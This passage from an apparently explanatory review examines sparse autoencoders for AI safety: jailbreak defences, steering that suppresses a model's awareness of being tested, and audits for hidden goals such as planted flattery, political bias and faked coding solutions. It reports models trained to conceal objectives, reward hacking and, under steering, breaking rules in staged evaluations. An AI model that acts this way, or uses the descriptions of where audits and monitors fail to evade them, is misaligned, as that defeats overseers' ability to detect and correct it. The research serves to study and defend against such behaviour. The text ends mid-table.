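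Their safety score is 100 minus the average rating of how far replies help with the harmful request. A defence can score well by making the model useless, so they also measured general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. They then compared methods at the best safety score each could reach without losing more than a set number of points on any of the three. With that limit at 10 points, the safety scores on the 12 fixed jailbreaks were:

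| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | CAA | Safety reminder in the prompt | External filter on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta beat CAA on every model, by margins ranging from 0.4 points on Gemma-2-9B to 13.1 on Qwen. CC-Delta also did better on unseen jailbreaks for all four models, though CAA did better on familiar ones for Gemma-2-9B. Smith and colleagues found the opposite for monitoring, where performance on unfamiliar prompts dropped more for sparse probes than for linear probes.

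The advantage was larger against PAIR. With the limit at 25 points, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score from 17 to 67, while CAA reached only 18. On Gemma-2-9B, CC-Delta scored 34 and CAA scored 22. But 25 points is a large loss to allow, and Llama's average over the three measures of usefulness fell from 84.5 to 71.4.

Two defences that don't edit activations beat CC-Delta in some tests. A reminder to behave responsibly, placed before the user's message, did better on Llama with almost no loss of usefulness. The external filter, OpenAI's Moderation API, scored higher on every model at the 10-point limit, including against PAIR. CC-Delta can reach higher safety than the filter if the developer accepts more damage to the model's usefulness, and the two can be used together. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because the researchers assumed that it didn't affect usefulness and did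 not count harmless prompts that it might block.

Training the model itself also sometimes worked better. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model to stay safe while an attacker perturbs its activations, gave Qwen a safety score of 79.5 and lowered its average usefulness by less than 2 points. It used about twice as much training data as CC-Delta and produced a single fixed setting, while a developer can adjust CC-Delta's strength after training.

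The equation for the CAA vector suggests that the SAE helped by leaving out parts of that vector, and the paper's experiments on Llama support this. Averaging over all tokens and ranking latents only by the size of their shift, which is close to doing CAA in latent space, made the model safe but nearly useless. Restoring either the token matching or the statistical test alone was not enough. Applying the token matching to CAA without an SAE did not improve safety at all. The SAE helped by providing separate units that a statistical test could accept or reject.

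Reconstruction quality did not predict the defence's success, since neither FVU nor L0 reliably tracked the result across 13 SAEs. Good results usually required tens to hundreds of latents, and few of the inspected latents were easy to interpret. The descriptions of the 25 highest-ranked latents on Llama included freedom of speech, Java classes and health-conscious drinks. All 25 became less active inside a jailbreak, and only six were active there at all. The defence seems to work by restoring signals that jailbreaks suppress, but the descriptions do not explain what those signals are.

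### A failure to correct clinical errors

In March 2026, Basu, Patel and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B, and 144 of these involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards and missed the other 79. Yet linear probes on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, so the activations contained information about the hazards even when the model failed to act on it.

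The researchers trained an SAE on layer 14 and found 3,695 latents associated with hazards. In one run, they clamped the top 20 to their average strength on the hazards the model had caught, and in another, to twice that strength. Neither edit corrected any of the 79 missed hazards or disrupted any of the 65 correct detections. Clamping random latents had no effect either.

Steering with an ordinary vector worked better. The team subtracted the average activation on missed hazards from the average on detected ones and added a large multiple of the difference at layer 23. This corrected 19 of the 79 misses, leaving 76% in place, and disrupted 4 of the 65 correct detections. The team tested the vector on the same cases they used to build it. At a tenth of the strength, it did no better than a random direction.

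Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change at layer 14. That may be part of the explanation, but a simpler possibility is that clamping changed little in the first place. Clamping adds (c − z_i)d_i, which is small when the latent's activation z_i is already near its target c. The team chose latents that distinguish hazards from harmless cases, and the probes show that missed hazards already look like hazards inside the model. Those latents may have been almost as active on missed hazards as on detected ones, leaving little for clamping to change. The ordinary vector was better suited to correcting misses because it came from the difference between missed and detected hazards.

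The SAE was also unusually weak. The team trained it on 62,662 activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 latents, all from the 400 cases in the test. Morise trained an SAE for a model of similar size on 77 million. About 1,455 latents were active on each token, compared with the 64 to 400 or so in most of the SAEs discussed above, so editing 20 of them changed only about 1.4% of the active latents. The team believed no ready-made SAE existed for the model, but Assogba and colleagues used a public one for Qwen-2.5-7B.

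The team's method of counting detections adds further uncertainty. They searched each response for phrases such as "call 911", which could miss a response that improved without using one of the listed phrases. A more flexible search raised the count of hazards caught by the unedited model from 65 to 105.

The study is therefore weak evidence against SAE steering in general, and it cannot show whether reconstruction error caused the failure. It is more persuasive evidence that a model can represent a fact clearly enough for a probe to detect it and still not act on it. Every edit tested left most of the errors uncorrected. For this use, a probe that alerts a clinician may be safer than trying to steer the model towards the right answer.

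### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Anthropic used steering in the safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Evaluators place a model in staged situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, but Sonnet 4.5 often recognised these as tests, so its good behaviour might have depended on that recognition. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to check this by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested.

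The team looked for latents that had become more active on the staged prompts during training. One of them responded to fake or suspicious content. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the team steered with such latents and with ordinary vectors, made by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional.

In one scenario, the model had to improve a content filter without using real user data marked "do not use". It normally refused to use the data, but with the latent suppressed it trained on it while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In another, the model managed mining equipment whose runoff was poisoning villages downstream. It normally identified the scenario as a test and declined to continue, but with the latent suppressed it kept maximising production.

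Interpretability researchers outside Anthropic have summarised the result as a rise in measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%, and have noted that SAE directions did not beat ordinary steering vectors. Anthropic also reports that suppressing these representations generally increased misbehaviour, but never above the rates of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* makes the same point, and stresses that the result does not mean the model is secretly misaligned. The rise shows that the original tests were misleading, but not that Sonnet 4.5 was worse than its predecessors.

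The latents also explained only a little of the model's normal behaviour. Anthropic checked whether their activity predicted which of 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention being in a test, it did so better than chance, but only weakly. The company concluded that awareness of being tested was one of several reasons for the improved behaviour. It also noted that the effect need not involve deliberate deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its principles.

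For this kind of experiment, an incomplete description of the concept matters even if the steering works by addition and the reconstruction error cancels. A developer who wants a model to refuse more jailbreaks can measure refusals and adjust the steering until there are enough. But Anthropic wanted to know how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test at all. If the directions the team suppressed did not capture all of that suspicion, the model could still have partly suspected a test, and the measured rate of misbehaviour would then be too low.

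The rate could also be too high. A latent for fake or suspicious content may help the model recognise wrongdoing as well as tests, so suppressing it could make the model less wary of a poisoned river for reasons unrelated to evaluation. An ordinary steering vector has the same weakness, because the real and fictional scenarios it contrasts may differ in other ways. Lower reconstruction error would not show which explanation is right. Tests realistic enough that the model does not recognise them would avoid the problem, and Anthropic concluded that evaluators need such tests.

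## Can an incomplete dictionary reveal hidden goals in an audit?

An SAE with gaps in its dictionary can still help uncover a hidden goal, because an auditor needs only one latent that hints at the goal and can then test the suspicion in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used such an SAE to investigate why narrow training had made GPT-4o broadly malicious. However, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours and found that SAEs helped little, while the best tools that only prompted the model found far more.

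### Searching without labels

An auditor has no labelled examples with which to train a linear probe, but can look for clues among an SAE's latents. The search usually goes as follows:

1. Write prompts that might bring out the hidden behaviour, such as questions about the model's goals, and run the model on them.
2. Record which latents are active and rank them, either by strength or by how much stronger they are than in an earlier version of the model.
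3. Read the passages that activate the top latents most, or read the labels that a language model has written from those passages.
4. Form a hypothesis about what the model is hiding.
5. Test the hypothesis by other means, for example by starting conversations that should trigger the behaviour or by steering the model.

The auditor never has to run the model on the reconstruction, so reconstruction error matters only as a sign that the dictionary may lack a useful latent.

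How much a missing latent matters depends on how many other latents could have raised the same suspicion. Suppose a hidden goal affects n concepts, and the dictionary has a usable latent for each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

chance of at least one lead = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, most of the SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data. If an SAE has an 8% chance of learning each concept, independently of the others, it will usually give an auditor no lead on a hidden goal that affects only one concept. If the goal affects 30 concepts, the chance of at least one lead rises to 92%. The real chance is probably lower, because an SAE trained on little text about a subject may miss many related concepts together. The auditor also has to notice the useful latent among thousands of irrelevant ones.

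### Auditing games

To measure whether an audit works, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, created one by training a model to pursue *reward hacking*, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers intended. They then trained it to conceal this objective and asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

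The game also produced auditing methods that need no SAE. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

Four attempts on one model are too few to show how much an SAE helps beyond questioning the model or searching its training data. Human auditors also can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could repeat it many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions.

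The agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings more than tripled the success rate, to 42%, through better use of the available evidence rather than a more complete description of the model. Both success rates are for the whole set of tools, so they don't show what any single tool contributed.

### SAEs against prompting in AuditBench

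AuditBench makes that comparison possible. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to coding problems. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it, including accounts of fictional tests in which researchers had observed it.

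Many of the resulting models revealed their planted behaviour when asked directly, which would have made the audits too easy. The team therefore trained every model not to reveal it, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training models not to reveal them gave 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. This test is lenient because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

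| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Simple versions of three prompting tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |

Prefilling makes the model start its reply with chosen words, user sampling makes it write the user's message, and text completion makes it continue a text outside any conversation. In the automated versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results. The simple versions offered the same abilities, but the agent had to think of the prompts itself, and it used the tools poorly. For example, in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

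Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. They used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model. Their tool recorded the 50 most active latents at each token of 50 general prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed latents related only to grammar or formatting, and discarded tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme. The agent received the labels of the latents that were left.

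This design may understate what an SAE can do. The agent couldn't choose the prompts, so if it suspected a bias about regulation, it couldn't check which latents were active while the model discussed regulation. But the fixed prompts don't fully explain the weak result. *Activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, were limited to the same 50 prompts and were still among the strongest tools that used the model's internals.

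#### A case where the SAE helped

One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. One version was trained on documents and had the milder suppression of confessions. The agent found the behaviour in that version in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the model revealed its bias.

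If the dictionary had lacked those latents, the agent would probably have done little better than with chat alone. But an auditor who could choose other tools would have done just as well, because the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, 15 with automated prefilling and 15 with automated text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to show a tool making a difference, so it isn't typical of the SAE's performance.

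#### Two failures with different causes

Another model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing programs that returned the expected test answers. The SAE gave the agent a useful lead, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for faked solutions. A more complete dictionary might not have helped, because the agent didn't follow up on the evidence it already had.

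A third kind of model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped reveal this. But with automated user sampling, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The prompts may explain the difference. There is no reason to expect a latent for flattering Anthropic staff to be active on general prompts that don't mention the company, even if the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly.

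The description of the SAE tool gives no reconstruction score, so the experiment can't show whether a more accurate SAE would have done better. The SAE may also have fitted these models less well than the model it was trained on, because training a new behaviour into a model can create or strengthen directions that the dictionary doesn't cover.

#### How far the comparison generalises

How well the prompting tools worked depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the milder suppression, and in 82.6% with the stronger one. The training documents described the behaviour, so these models could often reproduce the description when continuing a text. On conversation-trained models with the stronger suppression, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the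 twelve lowered the agent's success rate.

Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future model with a goal of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so goals that develop gradually could be harder to find. Prompting isn't always enough to audit a model. In an auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

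### A malicious persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's work on GPT-4o is a stronger success for SAEs, but on an easier problem. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

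The team wanted to know what training on bad car advice had changed inside the model. They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token, trained on GPT-4o before it became a chat model. Their search had four steps:

1. Run the model on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and find the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most.
2. Add each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o and measure whether its answers become malicious.
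3. Take the 40 latents with the strongest effect, adjust the steering strength for each one so that the answers stay coherent, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment.
4. Read the texts that activate those ten.

The latent with the strongest effect responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and suppressing it made the retrained models less malicious. Several other latents concerned sarcasm or deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the malicious characters because they made such advice more likely.

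The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. When the team mixed good and bad training examples, the latent's activation rose noticeably at 5% bad data, while the model scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

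#### Could the search have worked without knowing the problem?

The team already knew about the misalignment and had prompts that revealed it, advantages a real auditor would lack. To make the task more realistic, they repeated the first step using only examples from the training data.

| Latent | Rank using the misalignment prompts | Rank using only the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
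| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Not in the top 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |

An auditor who read the first 100 of the 2.1 million latents would therefore have seen the four most important ones, along with 96 others. The team identified which ones mattered by steering the model and measuring malicious answers, which required knowing what to measure. Wang and colleagues don't know how well this step would work for an unknown problem.

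The paper lists other reasons why the audit was easy. The misbehaviour was common, and a language model could recognise it. The harmful training was short and narrow, so its effects were likely to be among the most noticeable changes inside the model. By contrast, full chat training might change thousands of latents for harmless reasons.

#### Did the gaps in the dictionary matter?

Wang and colleagues list the settings they used to train the SAE but give no reconstruction score. Its reconstruction error was probably substantial. According to Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, an SAE this sparse would leave between 18% and 20% of the variance unexplained, however large its dictionary. If GPT-4o is similar, the audit succeeded even though the SAE left at least 18% of the variance unexplained.

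If the dictionary had lacked the toxic persona latent, the result would have been weaker but still useful. The three sarcasm latents would still have ranked in the top 100, and steering with them also caused misalignment, so the team would probably still have suspected that the training had strengthened undesirable characters. The loss would have hurt early warning more, because the sarcasm latents were less effective at detecting bad training data.

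An SAE may not have been necessary either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Soligo and colleagues' (2025) finding that separately trained misaligned models shared nearly the same direction in activation space. The 2026 paper also reports finding the relevant directions before training any misaligned model. Unlike a direction found by comparing activations, an SAE latent comes with examples that suggest what it means. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they base this on their experience rather than a controlled comparison.

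### SAE findings in system cards

A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes using SAE features and other interpretability methods to investigate the model's behaviour. It then published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, in April 2026.

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos assessment, Anthropic trained the SAE on activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a version of Mythos partway through its later training. That version was much closer to the model under investigation, which should reduce the mismatch that affected the AuditBench tool. To find the latents that mattered for a given action, the team used gradients to estimate each one's influence on the output. The latents' labels included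 "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

Sparse autoencoder latents can help investigators interpret an action they have already seen. If a model deletes files after breaking a rule, active latents for avoiding suspicion suggest concealment; if those latents are inactive, the deletion might be routine tidying. This differs from discovering a hidden goal because the investigators already know from the transcript where to look.

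#### Do the tools add anything to the transcript?

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether tools of this kind explain behaviour better than the transcript alone. The researchers first found unexpected behaviours, such as a coding mistake, in ordinary transcripts. An AI agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how each edit changed the frequency of the behaviour over 30 responses.

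In one case, a model wrote a faulty function for generating random numbers. The proposed explanation was that the names of the function's inputs had misled the model. The researchers could test this by renaming the inputs in the prompt and checking whether the mistake went away.

They then gave another agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The agent had to estimate the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also make five requests to a tool that read the model's activations. The tool was an SAE, an activation oracle or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in words and is trained to rebuild the activation from that description.

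None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predicting model. The researchers had chosen these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. The tools usually identified both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. They almost never indicated whether the feature had caused the behaviour.

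Anthropic introduced natural-language autoencoders partly because SAE outputs are hard to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company writes that its earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". The negative result suggests that readable output doesn't solve the whole problem, because a clear description of what a model represents may not reveal what causes its behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues don't conclude that the findings in system cards are worthless. They tested mostly simple behaviours, while system cards often concern more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. The more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer internal representations. System cards also include claims about what a model believed, for example that it "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". A latent may be evidence for such a claim even if it predicts nothing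 about edited prompts.

However, such claims often imply a cause. The claim that a model thought an action was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing this by changing the prompt or the activations, much as Anthropic did when it suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

They also note that most case studies in system cards do not compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how a missing latent would have affected the audit. Losing the latent could have changed the investigators' conclusion if it was the first sign of concealment, but would have removed only supporting evidence if the transcript already made concealment obvious.

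### Finding flaws in datasets

Even researchers who reported negative results agree that SAEs have a more modest use in finding mistakes in data. In a procedure much like an audit, a researcher takes two classes of text, finds the latents whose activity differs most between them, and checks whether any of the differences are accidental. Smith and colleagues used this method to discover that a latent for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones.

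Subhash and Josh describe two more examples from the 113-task probing study. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to pick out ungrammatical sentences that had been mislabelled as grammatical. Smith and colleagues add that this latent alone was about as accurate as the dataset's labels. The other dataset contained AI-written and human-written texts. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could do well at telling them apart without learning anything about writing style.

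The researchers first thought that only SAE probes could reveal such flaws. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, suggested finding which tokens in a large collection of text scored highest on an ordinary linear probe. To their surprise, this revealed the same flaws.

The simpler method can miss flaws when a dataset contains several. Suppose a probe gives full stops a score of 3 and a token that reveals a second flaw a score of 1. The highest-scoring tokens in a large collection will all be full stops, and the researcher may never see the second flaw. An SAE can list the two as separate latents. Subhash and Josh expect the simpler method to fail on some datasets for this reason. They also found SAEs considerably easier to use, because public tools already display the examples for each latent.

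*Data-Centric Interpretability* applies the same idea to records of models learning by trial and error. The researchers saved up to 250 active latents per token, or about six billion activation values across roughly 24 million tokens. They then looked for latents whose activity in the model's own text changed during training or differed between runs. Individual latents were often noisy or uninteresting, so the researchers had a language model interpret them in groups.

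Reconstruction quality matters little for these uses. The SAEs in Smith and colleagues' project lost some of the signal for harmful intent, but they still exposed the question-mark problem because that required only one latent for a common punctuation mark. The team doubted that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, though they could also have found it by reading the prompts.

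For this kind of work, the SAE doesn't have to come from the model that will use the data. Smith and colleagues point out that a researcher could check a dataset with a small model that already has public SAEs, then use the corrected data with a larger one. The small model's SAE may miss many things that the large model represents, but the flaws are in the text, so the researcher can confirm them by reading it.

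## Do SAEs that reconstruct better perform better on real tasks?

Once an SAE reconstructs activations reasonably well, reducing its error further does not reliably make it more useful, and one of the most accurate designs scores poorly on practical tests. Reconstruction still matters somewhat, since an SAE with random weights does far worse than a trained one. Most studies, though, compare a few similar SAEs on noisy benchmarks, which could hide a real benefit. Tests on artificial data with known features provide clearer evidence that an SAE can lower its error by blending features together.

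### Newer designs

Papers that propose new SAE designs have mostly judged them by proxies such as reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues object that these scores are easy to optimise and may not reflect a better understanding of the model. When they tested successive designs, reconstruction improved, but performance on their probing tasks did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

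*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores SAEs on a wider range of tests, including whether they can be used to edit one concept without disturbing others. Two SAE designs show how far these scores can diverge from reconstruction quality.

A *Matryoshka* SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and requires the early ones to work as a dictionary by themselves. Its training loss adds up several reconstruction errors:

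loss = Σ ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, and the sum runs over a few values of m, for example 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The early latents have to cover common, general concepts, which costs some accuracy when the whole dictionary is in use.

A *Matching Pursuit* SAE selects its latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. This is slower than an ordinary encoder but usually reconstructs better, because each selection takes the previous ones into account.

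Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, score well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly. The Matryoshka SAEs' improvement on practical tests therefore did not come from more accurate reconstruction.

### Steering with one latent or several

Assogba and colleagues' jailbreak defence fits the same pattern, since neither FVU nor L0 tracked its success across 13 SAEs. However, the finding cannot extend to arbitrarily bad SAEs, because if the latents were noise, the statistical test that selects them would have nothing useful to select.

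Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied a different kind of usefulness. A developer who knows what each latent does by itself may want to predict what several will do together. To measure how well this works, they took the following steps for each prompt:

1. Find the 16 most active latents at one layer and token.
2. Remove the contributions of a random subset of them and leave everything else in place, including the reconstruction error.
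3. Let the model continue, and record a number that describes its behaviour, such as how strongly it prefers the correct form of a verb.
4. Repeat this for 384 subsets. Use 256 of them to fit a model that gives each latent a fixed effect and adds the effects up, then test its predictions on the other 128.

Their main measure, which they call the *SAE additivity residual*, is:

additivity residual = squared prediction error / variance of the behaviour

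A residual of 0 means the effects add up. Suppose the behaviour scores 4 when two latents are both present, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is. The best additive model predicts 3.5, 1.5 and −0.5, which leaves 11% of the variance unexplained. In the three main models, at the layers Ma and colleagues studied most closely, the typical residual was between 2% and 8%, so adding up individual effects usually worked well.

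They then compared how well this residual and FVU indicate bad predictions. One kind of bad prediction is a *sign error*, where the additive model gets the direction of a change wrong, for example by predicting that removing some latents will strengthen a behaviour when it weakens it. The other is *selection regret*, the score lost by choosing the subset that the model predicts will score highest instead of the one that does. The table shows rank correlations for six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, a small Google model.

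| Behaviour | FVU and sign error | Additivity residual and sign error | FVU and regret | Additivity residual and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | −0.080 | 0.269 | 0.011 | 0.220 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | −0.114 | 0.430 | 0.005 | 0.235 |
| Naming the right recipient | −0.013 | 0.396 | 0.028 | 0.199 |

The values in the FVU columns are all close to zero, and those for sign error are slightly negative. If poor reconstruction made the predictions worse, all of these values would be clearly positive.

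This is weaker evidence against reconstruction than it looks. The error stayed in the activation throughout, so the experiment excluded the most direct way that poor reconstruction could do damage. The correlations also pool 1,800 measurements per behaviour from individual prompts, so they mostly show that prompts with a high FVU aren't harder to predict, rather than that SAEs with a low average FVU are no better. The additivity residual also has an advantage because it comes from the same fitted model as the two kinds of bad prediction.

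Another experiment by Ma and colleagues separates reconstruction from usefulness more cleanly. They replaced the 16 latents' contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same directions and had exactly the same total, so both sets described the activation equally accurately. The SAE's own latents had a lower typical residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in the open model Mistral-7B, the typical residual was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the mixtures. For comparing numbers in the same model, the two were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066. How an SAE divides up an activation can therefore matter a lot even when the reconstruction doesn't change.

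The effect of steering with several latents at once was much harder to predict. The team took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1-8B and measured how 1,024 combinations of them affected the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Adding up the individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and allowing for interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%. A more accurate reconstruction would not remove these interactions by itself, because they arise from the model's nonlinear processing of the edited activations.

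### High scores from broken SAEs

Some benchmark scores don't depend on the SAE's reconstruction. Chanin showed this in May 2026 by damaging a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. In one version he shuffled the decoder, so that each latent kept its activation strengths but got another latent's direction. In the other he randomised the weights and adjusted a threshold to keep the same number of latents active.

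| Test | What it measures | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Classifying text with five latents, on a few datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | The same, on 113 tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a description of a latent predicts when it is active | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact about something, such as a city's country, but not others | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
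| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing an accidental pattern from a probe by ablating latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Damaging one probe but not related ones by ablating latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

An SAE with a shuffled decoder cannot reconstruct activations, but its scores on the first three tests did not change beyond noise. Those tests use only the encoder's output, as a monitor built on latents does. Its scores collapsed on the other three tests, which edit the model's activations or a probe's inputs and so need the correct decoder directions.

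The last column shows that very bad SAEs perform worse, but also that a random projection can get a respectable score. Chanin warns that someone who saw its score of 0.745 on the 113 tasks might mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

Heap and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on randomised language models received interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on real models. According to Chanin's summary, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretation, sparse probing and causal editing. Chanin's own random SAE did clearly worse than the trained one, so the result seems to depend on how one builds the baseline.

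A low reconstruction error does not identify a unique dictionary either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), whose work Chanin cites, found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. Reconstruction error is far more repeatable. When Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each, the four versions ranked in the same order by squared error every time, and almost none of the variation in error came from the random start. These were different SAEs, so the comparison only suggests that two training runs could reach the same FVU while only one learned the latent that would have revealed a hidden goal to an auditor.

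### Could noise be hiding a real benefit?

Several of the findings above are failures to detect a relationship, and a small or noisy study can fail to detect a strong one. Noise in the benchmark scores weakens a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is not noise)

A narrow range of SAEs weakens it too. If the SAEs in a study have only a fraction u of the usual spread in reconstruction error, a correlation of r shrinks to:

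r_narrow = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose reconstruction quality and task performance have a correlation of 0.8 across all SAEs, but a study uses SAEs whose reconstruction quality has only a third of the usual spread. The correlation in the study falls to 0.41. If half of the variation in benchmark scores is noise, it falls to 0.29. With 13 SAEs, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study would detect the relationship only about 15% of the time. A sweep of 13 SAEs therefore can't rule out a benefit from better reconstruction unless the SAEs differ widely in reconstruction quality and the scores are precise.

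Chanin's audit of SAEBench suggests that these problems are serious. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread in scores, he calculated how much two SAEs' scores must differ for a single run of each to tell them apart. For the 113-task probing test with five latents, a difference of 0.008 is enough. For SCR with 500 ablated latents, the difference must be 0.086, about a quarter of the average score. For TPP at its standard setting of ten latents, the same calculation gives about 0.04, more than the average score of 0.025.

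SCR and TPP have worse problems than noise. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fall as an SAE trains, as if training made it worse. At SCR's standard setting of ten latents, its score also fell for two of the four SAEs that Chanin followed through training. He recommends that researchers stop using both tests. This weakens the evidence from SAEBench, because any overall ranking of designs that includes these two scores relies partly on faulty tests.

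The remaining tests are better, but none separates SAEs as clearly as reconstruction error does. Chanin compared the differences between four SAEs with the random fluctuation in each SAE's score during training:

| Measure | Differences between SAEs, relative to fluctuation |
|---|---|
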